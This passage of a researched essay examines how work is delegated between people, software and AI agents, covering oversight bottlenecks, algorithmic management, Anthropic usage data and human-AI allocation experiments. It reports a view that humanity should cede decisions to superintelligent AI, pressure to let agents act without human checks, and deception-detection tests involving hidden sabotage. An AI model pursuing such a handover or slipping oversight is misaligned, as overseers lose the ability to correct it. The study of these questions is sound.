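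The nurse's advantage lasts only while the software can't get the facts she knows. An AI system can ask the staff or read the messages in which they swap shifts, but they may not trust it. Nurses might tell her about a sick father but keep it from a system that the hospital owns, and that reluctance could protect her role for longer than any technical limit.

### Checking what comes back

A person who can't judge her agents' results doesn't really direct them. Peng didn't have to read 13 million lines, because Lean checked every step and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. Microsoft makes a similar point about programming, where code either passes its tests or fails them. Agents can use the test results to correct their own work, and without such a signal "delegation stalls". A legal or marketing department would first have to define good work and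 find a way to measure it.

Good tests help people keep control of the goal, but they also make it easier to assign daily tasks without people. Once agents can check their own work, no person needs to review each piece before the next one starts.

Where there is no such test, somebody has to read the work, and human attention is again the bottleneck. Suppose an agent boss takes ten minutes to check each piece. In an eight-hour day she can check 48, while her agents finish 480. She reads one in ten, which puts her in the café owner's position. If 1 percent of the pieces contain a serious mistake, she catches about one every two days and misses more than four a day. She can still estimate from her spot checks roughly how often the agents go wrong. That is enough when mistakes are frequent and do little harm, but it offers little protection against a rare mistake that could ruin the firm.

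She could have other agents do the reading, as the company studied by He and colleagues increasingly did, but then she would depend on those agents' judgement too. People also differ in how well they use AI advice. Schneier and Sanders cite research from Harvard Medical School in which AI tools improved some doctors' diagnoses and worsened others'.

Competition may leave people less time to check agents' work. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic observes that today's institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and expects some of them to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

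### Answering for the work, and wanting it

When a job goes wrong, customers and courts look for somebody to hold responsible. Schneier and Sanders recommend always passing a customer's case to a human representative when it needs an unusual solution or a special concession, especially if legal duties or money are at stake. Microsoft warns that "accountability doesn't scale with delegation", since one person can delegate far more work than she can supervise.

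How much accountability keeps people involved depends on what the responsible person stands to lose. An electrician who could lose her licence has good reason to keep control over who wires the building. A manager whose employer would pay the damages has less reason to look closely. If companies come to treat AI errors as an insurable cost, they will need a person to sign for the work but not to follow it, and that person will have at most a veto.

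The last assumption is that people want to stay in charge. Many say they do, including most of those whom Lubars and Tan surveyed, but their preference has more effect in some settings than in others. Someone planning her own garden can keep choosing the roses for as long as she enjoys it, because she is also the customer. An employee's preference counts only as far as her employer shares it. If a rival's agents plan in an hour what her team plans in a week, the employer loses money by keeping the team on the job.

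Parts of the delegator's role are also dull. People who say they want to be in charge probably don't mean that they want to read the output of a hundred agents. They seem more likely to keep choosing the goals, which is interesting and takes little time, and to give up the scheduling. Voters could still insist on human control where employers and customers would give it up. In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies began to argue about this in public.

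### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that, according to sources, a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Some employees believed that humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. They argued that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compared this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

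Executives at other companies had been speaking against this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month, he had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

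Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency" and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

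Amodei treated the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, as a separate matter, and said his view of it was mixed. He argued that such automation is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives, but that some of it might have to slow or stop to limit job losses, or to keep AI from building more powerful AI with too little supervision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Axios stood by its report, which had included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

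Mills had drawn on Amodei's earlier remarks. In November 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would become principal investigators, the role of running a research laboratory, and that "they'll be ordering humans" or other AI systems around. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists giving directions to humans among the things a powerful AI could do. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if AI would make better decisions.

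Altman and Amodei therefore agree that AI should not govern, and Wang's statement suggests a similar view. The three said little about who should assign daily work. Wang and Altman were discussing society and the future, and neither mentioned who should plan a laboratory's week. An AI system that completes a whole project also has to decide which steps the project needs and who or what does each one. If a step required manual work at the bench, the system could assign it to a technician without violating any of the principles that Wang, Altman and Amodei defended that month, as long as people had chosen the laboratory's purpose.

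## Software that already assigns work for its owners, and how delegation is divided today

The executives who argued that November about AI and society did not discuss daily work, which software was already assigning to drivers, warehouse pickers and hospital staff. Many labour scholars start from this fact. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on living and working conditions, observes that much of the debate is about AI's potential to transform whole occupations, although workers already feel its influence more directly through algorithmic management. On this third view, whose interests the machine serves matters more than whether a person or a machine assigns the work.

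### From a forecast to a suspension

In *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic management" and studied how drivers for Uber and Lyft, then new companies, responded to software that assigned their trips, gave them information and evaluated them. By April 2016 Uber had more than 450,000 drivers in 68 countries, according to Rosenblat and Hwang (2016). Drivers started work by signing in to an app, and the company's software distributed the rides and fares.

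Suppose a concert ends at 10:30 on a Friday night. A ride-hailing system uses data from earlier Fridays and concerts to forecast how many people will want a ride and where. It may raise fares near the hall so that drivers head there before the crowd leaves.

Once the requests come in, the system matches passengers with drivers. Say driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and four from the second, while driver B is three minutes from the first and nine from the second. If the first passenger gets the nearest driver, A takes that trip and B takes the other, and they drive eleven minutes in total to the pick-ups. The opposite match takes seven. A system that considers both requests together will send A to the second passenger, and A has no way of knowing that a closer one was waiting.

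The app then instructs the driver where to go and gives her a few seconds to accept. It monitors her position, her speed and the trips she refuses. Afterwards the passenger gives her a star rating, and the software averages her ratings. Suppose the company suspends anyone whose average over the last 100 trips falls below 4.6. A driver with ninety ratings of five and ten of one is exactly at the limit. If her next passenger gives her a one and it replaces a five, her average drops to 4.56 and the software locks her out. Real thresholds vary, but Rosenblat and Hwang report that Uber and Lyft used ratings as a primary measure of whether to keep a driver.

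A warehouse can follow the same sequence. Forecast orders determine the size of the night shift, and a handheld scanner shows each picker the next shelf. The time between scans gives the picker's work rate, and a low rate brings a warning.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on such systems and identifies six mechanisms of control. Employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, to evaluate them by recording and rating, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding. The few seconds to accept a trip are a restriction, and the higher fare near the concert hall works as a recommendation. Kellogg and colleagues borrow the idea of the workplace as "contested terrain", where managers have long brought in technology, most recently dispatch software, to get the most value from labour, and workers have resisted.

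### Whom the software serves

The writer Cory Doctorow popularised the term "reverse centaur" for the worker's position in such a system. In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person helped by a machine, like a human head on a horse's strong body. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head, and the person supplies the body and keeps up with the machine's pace. Doctorow objects mainly to the people who choose this arrangement and profit from it.

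A small change to a dispatch rule can alter who benefits. Suppose one passenger is waiting and two drivers are free. Driver A is two minutes away and has had six trips today. Driver B is four minutes away and has had none. The software gives each driver a score and picks the lower one:

score = minutes to the passenger + w × trips already given today

If w is 0, A scores 2 and B scores 4, so A gets the trip. If w is 0.5, A scores 5 and B still scores 4, so B gets it and the passenger waits two minutes longer. B gets the trip whenever w is above one third. The rest of the system is almost the same in both cases, but somebody has to choose w. A company that competes on waiting times has a reason to keep it near zero, while a cooperative owned by its drivers might raise it.

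*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers' experiences, found that the company had significant indirect control over how drivers did their jobs, and concluded that gaps in information and power between company and driver were fundamental to that control. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats algorithmic management as a way to reorganise control and reshape the balance of power at work.

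Some researchers have tried giving workers a say in the rule. *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) explores designs in which platforms and workers set incentives together and drivers pool their data. For *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez ran a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturers, using a simulated management system that she could adjust to change both productivity and job quality. Such software can therefore serve different aims, though its owner still has to agree to the change.

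Ownership alone doesn't determine how software assigns work either. If a drivers' cooperative sets w at 0.5, some passengers will wait longer. If enough of them leave for a faster rival, the drivers will have fewer trips to share, even if they share them more fairly, and may end up voting for a rule much like the company's.

The ownership view also complicates Microsoft's promise that everyone can be an agent boss. An office worker who directs twenty agents still has something in common with a driver who takes orders from an app, since neither chose what the software is meant to achieve or owns the income it produces.

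### When the software makes the plan

People who expect AI to direct human workers can reply that dispatch software is a poor guide to how AI will delegate in the future, because it only picks who does a job. An agent like the one that hired the courier also decides which jobs need doing.

Official definitions draw this distinction. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of programmed procedures, with or without AI, to coordinate labour. It defines AI as a system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The formula above is algorithmic management but not AI, because people wrote the rule and chose w, and the software only does the arithmetic.

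This difference also affects how workers can bargain. Drivers who learn about w can demand a different value, and a union can write that value into an agreement. It is much harder to negotiate in advance over a task that an agent has not yet devised, so workers would have to bargain over limits instead, such as no night work without consent.

A labour scholar could answer that an agent still spends somebody's money to achieve somebody's goal. If a property company's agent discovers that repairs are cheapest at night, the company keeps the savings, just as it would if a manager had made night repairs a rule. That seems right about who gains, but ownership explains less about who decided. An owner who understands only a tenth of her agent's decisions may have plumbers working nights without ever having wanted that, and taking the firm away from her would not by itself make the next owner more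 attentive.

### How much work software assigns to people

Most figures on software that assigns work come from two large surveys, and neither separates software that follows dispatch rules from AI agents that plan. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers said whether their firms had any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90 percent of firms had at least one, compared with 81 percent in France, 78 percent in Germany and in Spain, 76 percent in Italy and 40 percent in Japan.

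Instruction tools are the category closest to delegation. They allocate schedules or activities, assign clients to workers or give instructions on how to do a task. In the four European countries, an average of 69 percent of firms had an instruction tool, 67 percent a monitoring tool and 35 percent an evaluation tool. In Japan, the figures were 25, 32 and 11 percent. In the United States, adoption averaged 90 percent across the three categories, and more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools.

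These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts as a user if it uses software to collect data on its workers, even if it never processes the data. The managers also answered for the whole firm, so a company that uses software to schedule only its delivery drivers counts the same as one that uses it to schedule everybody.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers instead. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Interviewers asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers or supervisors typically do. The main results exclude the self-employed.

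| What the automatic system does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars for performance | 13% |
| Ranks workers against their colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts after a low rating | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to allocate work | 4% |

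Assigning work is thus the management task that software does most often in Europe, while punishment is among the rarer ones. The OECD similarly found that 23 percent of firms across the six countries had tools for rewarding good performance, but only 14 percent had tools for sanctioning poor performance.

The share of workers who get tasks automatically ranges from 7 percent in Greece and Bulgaria to 40 percent in Poland. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that digitalisation, labour market flexibility, cultural values and institutions may contribute to these differences, but have not tested this. Workers whose only digital tools are mobile devices face 1.62 of the eight functions on average, compared with 0.90 for those who use only computers. The researchers think employers are using phones and tablets to bring the methods of ride-hailing platforms into ordinary manual jobs.

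The practice also seems to be growing. In a smaller exploratory survey in 2022, just over 10 percent of German workers and almost 20 percent of Spanish workers had their shifts allocated automatically. In the later survey, the shares were 23 and 32 percent. Differences between the surveys may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of the doubling in Germany.

The results only partly support the labour scholars' argument. Software assigns work to tens of millions of Europeans, most of whom have never driven for Uber. But few employees are full reverse centaurs, since software sets the pace of work for only one in twenty. Only about 2 percent of workers face every main type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once. These figures are probably too low because they leave out self-employed drivers and couriers.

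The gap between the OECD's 79 percent for Europe and the Commission's 24 percent is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of firms and the second a share of workers. If eight out of ten firms with 100 employees each use scheduling software, and each of the eight applies it to 30 people, then 80 percent of the firms use the software but it schedules only 240 of the 1,000 employees, or 24 percent. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also point out that the OECD counts monitoring tools, which they treat separately. Workers can also be wrong about whether software or a supervisor drew up their roster.

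### How much work people hand to AI

Anthropic's Economic Index provides regular statistics on delegation in the other direction, from people to AI, based on how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into five types and groups these into two categories, automation and augmentation. In automation, the user gives a direct order, such as "translate this document", or sends the result back for adjustment. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something.

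Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers one week in February. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 53 percent of conversations in Claude's chat product were augmentation, in which people work back and forth with Claude, rather than automation, in which they hand it a task. That was up from 52 percent in November 2025. Anthropic reported in January that automation was dominant among developers who build Claude into their own software, but its share there fell sharply by February.

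People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to delegate by giving it a direct order, and more likely to refine their work with it. They also got successful results more often, though early users may have differed from later ones to begin with.

A direct order can give Claude a whole task but very little authority, as when someone asks for a translation, which leaves it few choices. Someone who asks for a website leaves nearly all the choices to Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides by itself. Calculations and translations score low, and apps, games and presentations score high.

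Ratings in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, averaged 0.37 points above those in its chat products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when asking for the same kind of output. For example, a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of messages in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The difference was smaller but remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. People's willingness to delegate therefore seems to depend on the product as well as on what the AI can do.

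Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of it (Anthropic, 2025). Some took the phrase to mean work that needed no checking, while others allowed for light oversight. They handed over tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained or boring, and kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. Many expected to delegate more as the models improved.

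The models have improved a great deal since then, so the 20 percent figure is a poor guide to today. Anthropic's newer study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), measures something else. It found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that building tools to track agents and monitoring their work now take up 22 percent of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, up from 10 percent.

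Agents spend 80 percent of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. In a 50-minute session, the agent works for 10 minutes and waits for 40. Making the agent twice as fast would shorten the session to 45 minutes, but getting the person to answer twice as fast would shorten it to 30. A company that wants faster results therefore has a strong incentive to let agents proceed without asking. A milder option is to have each employee run several agents at once and accept that each is slow, since a waiting agent costs little.

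Some AI agents at Anthropic already delegate work to people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that personal agents read non-technical employees' messages and send those employees to-do lists. Most of the tasks come from the people who wrote the messages, but an employee who works down the list in order lets the agent set the order of her work.

### Shares of different things

These numbers measure different things. The OECD counts firms, the Commission's survey counts workers, the Economic Index counts conversations, the 2025 survey of engineers used their own estimates of their workload, and the 2026 study counts hours. Converting one measure into another would require information that nobody has collected, so the numbers don't show that people hand AI about twice as much work as software hands them.

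The Commission's survey counts a hospital porter who gets every job from an app the same as a clerk who gets one task a month that way. Conversations with Claude also vary in size, from translating a menu to building an accounting system. Their number depends partly on how the software works, because Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests. The March report classified each request as a separate task, so one job that a person delegated could appear as dozens.

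Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. In the Economic Index's survey, 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, which make up 4 percent of US employment.

The Commission's survey comes closest to a fair comparison because it asked the same people about using AI and about having tasks assigned by software. About 20 percent of EU workers used AI at least weekly in their main job, and 21 percent had tasks allocated to them automatically. But using AI isn't always delegating to it, and the software that allocated the tasks often wasn't AI. The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, before most workers could have used an agent that runs for hours.

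A better study would sample tasks instead of people or conversations. For each one, it would record who set the goal, who assigned the task, who carried it out and who was responsible for the result. It could then count how many tasks AI systems gave to people and how many people gave to AI systems.

### Where the three views disagree

People who expect AI to assign work, those who expect humans to keep assigning it, and those who care most about ownership disagree on several questions that evidence could settle.

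- Does an AI system allocate work better than a person when the same workers and tools are available to both? An experiment can give the two the same jobs to divide and compare the results, including on jobs where some of the useful facts are known only to the staff.
- Can an AI system run a workplace for months without people stepping in to rescue it? Its accounts would help to answer this, along with a record of every time somebody had to correct it.
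- Do people who keep the right to overrule an AI system use it well? Researchers could plant bad proposals among good ones and count how many of each the person in charge rejects.
- Do workers fare better under the same software when they own it or help to set its rules? If a drivers' cooperative and a company used similar dispatch systems and treated drivers alike, ownership would matter less than its advocates think.
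- Does it make a difference to workers whether their tasks come from a fixed rule or from an agent's own plan? Comparing how well they can predict, refuse and challenge assignments under each would test the claim that dispatch software is a poor guide to the future.
- When an assignment harms somebody, who pays? Court rulings and insurance claims will reveal whether the people who formally answer for AI systems have enough at stake to supervise them.
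- If AI takes over the allocation of work, who gets the gains? Wages, prices, profits and the number of managers in the firms that adopt it first would give an early indication.
- How long will AI systems go on needing human workers? The share of assignments that agents give to people, to robots and to other software would answer this more directly than forecasts of robot production.

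## Experiments on whether people or AI systems allocate work better

A simple rule for dividing work between two parties is to keep the tasks you are sure of and pass on the rest. Either a person or an AI system can follow this rule when working with the other, so researchers can test which of them delegates better. Passing on a task you would have got wrong can't make the result worse, however bad the other party is at it, but it is hard to know which tasks those are.

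Suppose a person and an AI have 100 photographs to label. Alone, the AI would label 80 correctly and the person 70. The AI estimates how likely each of its labels is to be right and passes the 25 photographs with the lowest estimates to the person. The AI would have labelled 10 of these correctly, and the person labels 17 correctly. Together they get 80 − 10 + 17 = 87 right, more than either would alone.

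If the person delegates instead and has no idea which of her labels are wrong, the 25 photographs she passes on are in effect a random selection. She gets 70 percent of the 75 she keeps right, or 52.5, and the AI gets 80 percent of the other 25 right, or 20. The total of 72.5 is higher than her own 70 but lower than the AI's 80. Passing on more photographs at random would bring the total closer to 80 but never above it. To beat the AI, she would have to pass on 25 that include fewer than ten she would have got right, assuming that the AI still got 20 of them right.

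The better delegator, whether a person or an AI, is the one with more metaknowledge, which means knowing which tasks one can do well. If the AI's scores were meaningless, it would be passing on 25 photographs at random, and the pair would get 60 + 17.5 = 77.5 right, fewer than if the AI had kept them all. Even an AI with meaningful scores can pass on too many. If it handed over the next 25 as well, of which it would get 22 right and the person 18, the total would drop from 87 to 83.

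One advantage of the AI, unrelated to metaknowledge, is that the person looks at only 25 photographs when it delegates. If she delegates, she has to look at all 100, because she can't tell how sure she is about a photograph until she has seen it.

### A hundred photographs and 902 people

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested the rule in both directions. Across two main experiments, 902 people from Mechanical Turk each worked through 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, with ten possible labels for each. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection, and the AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image-recognition system trained on the same collection. People earned a fixed fee plus five cents for each correct label, whether they or the AI had supplied it.

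The first experiment, in August 2018, divided 449 people into three groups. One group labelled every photograph. The second could hand any photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers. The third supplied the human answers for the condition in which the AI delegated.

| Who does the work | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
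| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, which can pass photographs to people | 87.0% |

The AI handed a photograph to a person whenever its score was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI by itself. Even a perfect division of the work would have reached only about 90 percent accuracy. People who could delegate did slightly better than those who couldn't, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

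However, nobody in the third group took instructions from the AI. They labelled all 100 photographs, and Fügener and colleagues later calculated what the results would have been if people had labelled only the photographs the AI delegated. This makes the comparison easier to interpret, because people did the same work whether or not the AI delegated. But it doesn't show how people would react to seeing only difficult photographs, which might make them more attentive or tire them.

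People may have delegated badly because they didn't know a good strategy, disliked giving work to an AI, or didn't know which of their labels were wrong. The second experiment, with 453 people, was designed to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked, another was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and for the third group the software delegated those photographs automatically.

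Dislike of the AI doesn't seem to have been the problem. People delegated 13 percent of the photographs without advice and 34 percent with it. But even a good strategy raised accuracy only slightly, from 74.8 percent to 76.7 percent with the advice and 77.5 percent with automatic delegation, which is about what the AI achieved alone.

The remaining explanation was poor metaknowledge, meaning that people misjudge their own abilities. People's certainty matched the actual difficulty of the easier photographs, but for the 41 photographs that fewer than 70 percent of people could label, neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people can't assess their own abilities correctly, and that this limits how well they can work with AI.

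The paper's own data suggest a milder conclusion, that people knew a fair amount about their own mistakes but not enough to improve on an AI that was already better than they were. On the photographs they kept, people in the first group were right 43 percent of the time when they rated their certainty 1, 52 percent at 2, 68 percent at 3 and 87 percent at 4. The AI's scores were also an unusually good guide to its accuracy. They implied that it would get 76.9 photographs right, and it got 77. The scores of an AI trained on different pictures might have been much less accurate.

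In a later experiment with 289 people, half saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated about as often as the rest and were no more accurate, so an hour of feedback didn't teach them when to delegate. Another later experiment used blurrier photographs than those the AI had learned from. The AI's accuracy fell from 77 to 54 percent, but its confidence scores remained useful. If it had passed every photograph with a score below 50 percent to a person, the pair's accuracy would have risen to about 63 percent, even though people alone got only 48 percent right.

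### How people use an AI that is better than they are

Pressing a button for each photograph is an artificial way to delegate. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), people could talk to the AI and work beside it. In October 2024, 2,234 people spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another person or a GPT-4o agent that could chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones. Participants didn't know in advance which kind of partner they had, but nearly everyone with an AI partner guessed correctly.

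The AI partners did 58 percent of the work on the text. Human partners did 50 percent on average, because each member of a human pair is the other's partner. When participants praised the AI's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Praise between people had no such effect. Ju and Aral suggest that participants handed over more work once they found out what the AI could do.

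Independent raters judged that people working with an AI wrote better text than people working with another person, but made slightly worse pictures. Those who delegated more tended to get better text, though their advertisements were more alike. In a test on the social network X, with about 4.9 million views, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. People with an AI partner produced 50 percent more advertisements each. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it is unclear how much of this increase came from the AI's help and how much from not having to agree with another person.

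People therefore delegate readily when the AI is easy to direct. The experiment can't show whether 58 percent of the text was the right share to give the AI, because the researchers didn't compare people's choices with any better division.

In many workplaces, people use AI in a third way, in which the AI gives advice on every case and a person decides whether to follow it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was the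 better of the two, and 0.46 better than people alone where people were. Tang and colleagues base their case for AI coordinators on this difference.

One set of experiments included in the analysis shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel-review readers could not reliably tell which of the AI's answers to reject, so they would have done better to accept them all.

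However, the meta-analysis is weak evidence that AI should allocate the work. It mostly shows that people often make poor use of advice from a better judge. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would do. Their average gain was 0.22, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Most of the experiments involved choosing between set options, which also produced losses on average but is only a small part of what people now use AI for. Creating something, such as a text or an image, produced a small average gain that could have been chance.

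### When an AI is confident and wrong

The AI in Fügener's experiment treated everyone as an average person. A more refined approach, called learning to defer, trains a system to decide case by case whether it or a particular expert is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI is 60 percent sure that a photograph shows a heron. Under the simple rule, it would pass the photograph to anyone with an average accuracy of 70 percent. If it had learned that this person identifies only half of all birds correctly, it would classify the photograph itself and send her a different one. To learn this, it would need records of her earlier answers, which are easy to collect for a radiologist who reads hundreds of scans but hard for a lawyer who handles four mergers a year.

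Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that researchers have tested most such methods on narrow prediction tasks with fairly weak AI. In their own experiment, GPT-5-mini (a small language model) and more than 420 people recruited online answered a much wider range of questions. Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. The table gives the accuracy of the AI and of a majority vote among the people who answered each question.

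| Set of questions | What it tests | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Looking up facts | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | A mixture of tasks | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic knowledge | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Detecting deception | 83.3% | 81.7% |
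| SHADE-Arena | Detecting deception | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Detecting deception | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All eight | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The software used the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high enough and the people's answer when it wasn't. Xu and colleagues tried several versions of this rule, and the best one got 69.3 percent right, 0.4 points more than the AI alone. One reason for the small gain is that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have got only about 78 percent right.

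The rule still captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain, because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the three deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes, as with the AI in the opening example. This did little damage only because the software left 93 to 99 percent of the questions with the AI.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, however, combining it with individual people did better than either alone, although the gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used majority votes. The experiment was much too small to detect a difference of 0.4 points reliably, and the researchers did not recruit any of the people for their expertise. A group of physicists might have caught many more of the AI's mistakes in advanced science.

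It may be better to allocate questions by type than by confidence. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed warning signs that they knew from everyday fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations. In FACTS Search, people did well on questions that a single search could answer, and the AI did well on those that needed several steps. An AI could use these differences to allocate questions even if it could not estimate how likely it was to be wrong.

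Xu and colleagues also let the AI divide up the questions, which is closer to what a manager does. It split each question into an average of about nine parts, answered them, sent people the roughly one-fifth it was least sure about, and then combined all the answers. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised accuracy over people's unaided answers by 25 points for long texts and 10 points for looking up facts. It made no difference for detecting deception and lowered accuracy by 42 points for advanced science. Each test had only about 15 of these questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

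The failure on deception came from how the model divided the work. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about their garden, the model listed subtasks about gardening. None involved checking whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people were never asked to judge this. An AI that breaks up a large job can omit the most important part, even if it sends every part it lists to the right person. This can't happen with photographs, because they arrive as separate tasks.

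### Asking for help in the middle of a job

Tang and colleagues tested delegation within a longer job using *Human Tool*, their design in which the AI runs the workflow. Sixteen people planned trips and another sixteen outlined stories. Each person did one job with the AI in charge and a similar one with an ordinary chatbot, where they had to divide up the work themselves. The day before, they had filled in a questionnaire about their skills, their knowledge and the decisions they wanted to keep. The AI used their answers to decide when to consult them, for example on whether comfort mattered more than price when it had found several suitable hotels.

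Travel plans made with the AI in charge scored 86.7 percent for accuracy, compared with 72.7 percent for the others. Accuracy meant keeping to requirements such as the budget, real flight numbers and no repeated restaurants. Independent readers also preferred stories written with the AI in charge, which won 61 percent of comparisons, against 37 percent for the rest. Story writers reported a fifth less mental effort with the AI in charge. Travel planners also reported less effort, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

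The results are promising, but they don't show that the AI allocated the work well. Neither arrangement had the AI work alone, so we can't tell whether it might have planned the trips just as accurately after one round of questions at the start. The AI in charge also encouraged people, guided them step by step and followed guidelines for friendly conversation, any of which could have improved the results regardless of who divided up the work. The sample was small, with sixteen people per job, and the paper reports only the statistically significant results. Some participants said they felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, which might matter more when planning a real wedding than a trip invented by researchers.

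Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a much larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It followed 647 customer-service workers through 680,676 chats in August 2024. For about half the workers, chosen at random, an AI agent began to handle some standard requests. These workers supervised the AI's chats while answering the harder requests themselves. They could take over at any time, and a monitoring program called them in when it detected a problem the AI couldn't solve or a customer getting frustrated.

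People eventually took over from the AI in 65 percent of the chats it had started. The table compares these chats with similar ones that workers in the other group handled from start to finish. Customers gave ratings from one to five.

| Why a person took over | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program detected a problem beyond the AI | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change |
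| The program detected frustration | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
| The worker decided to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |

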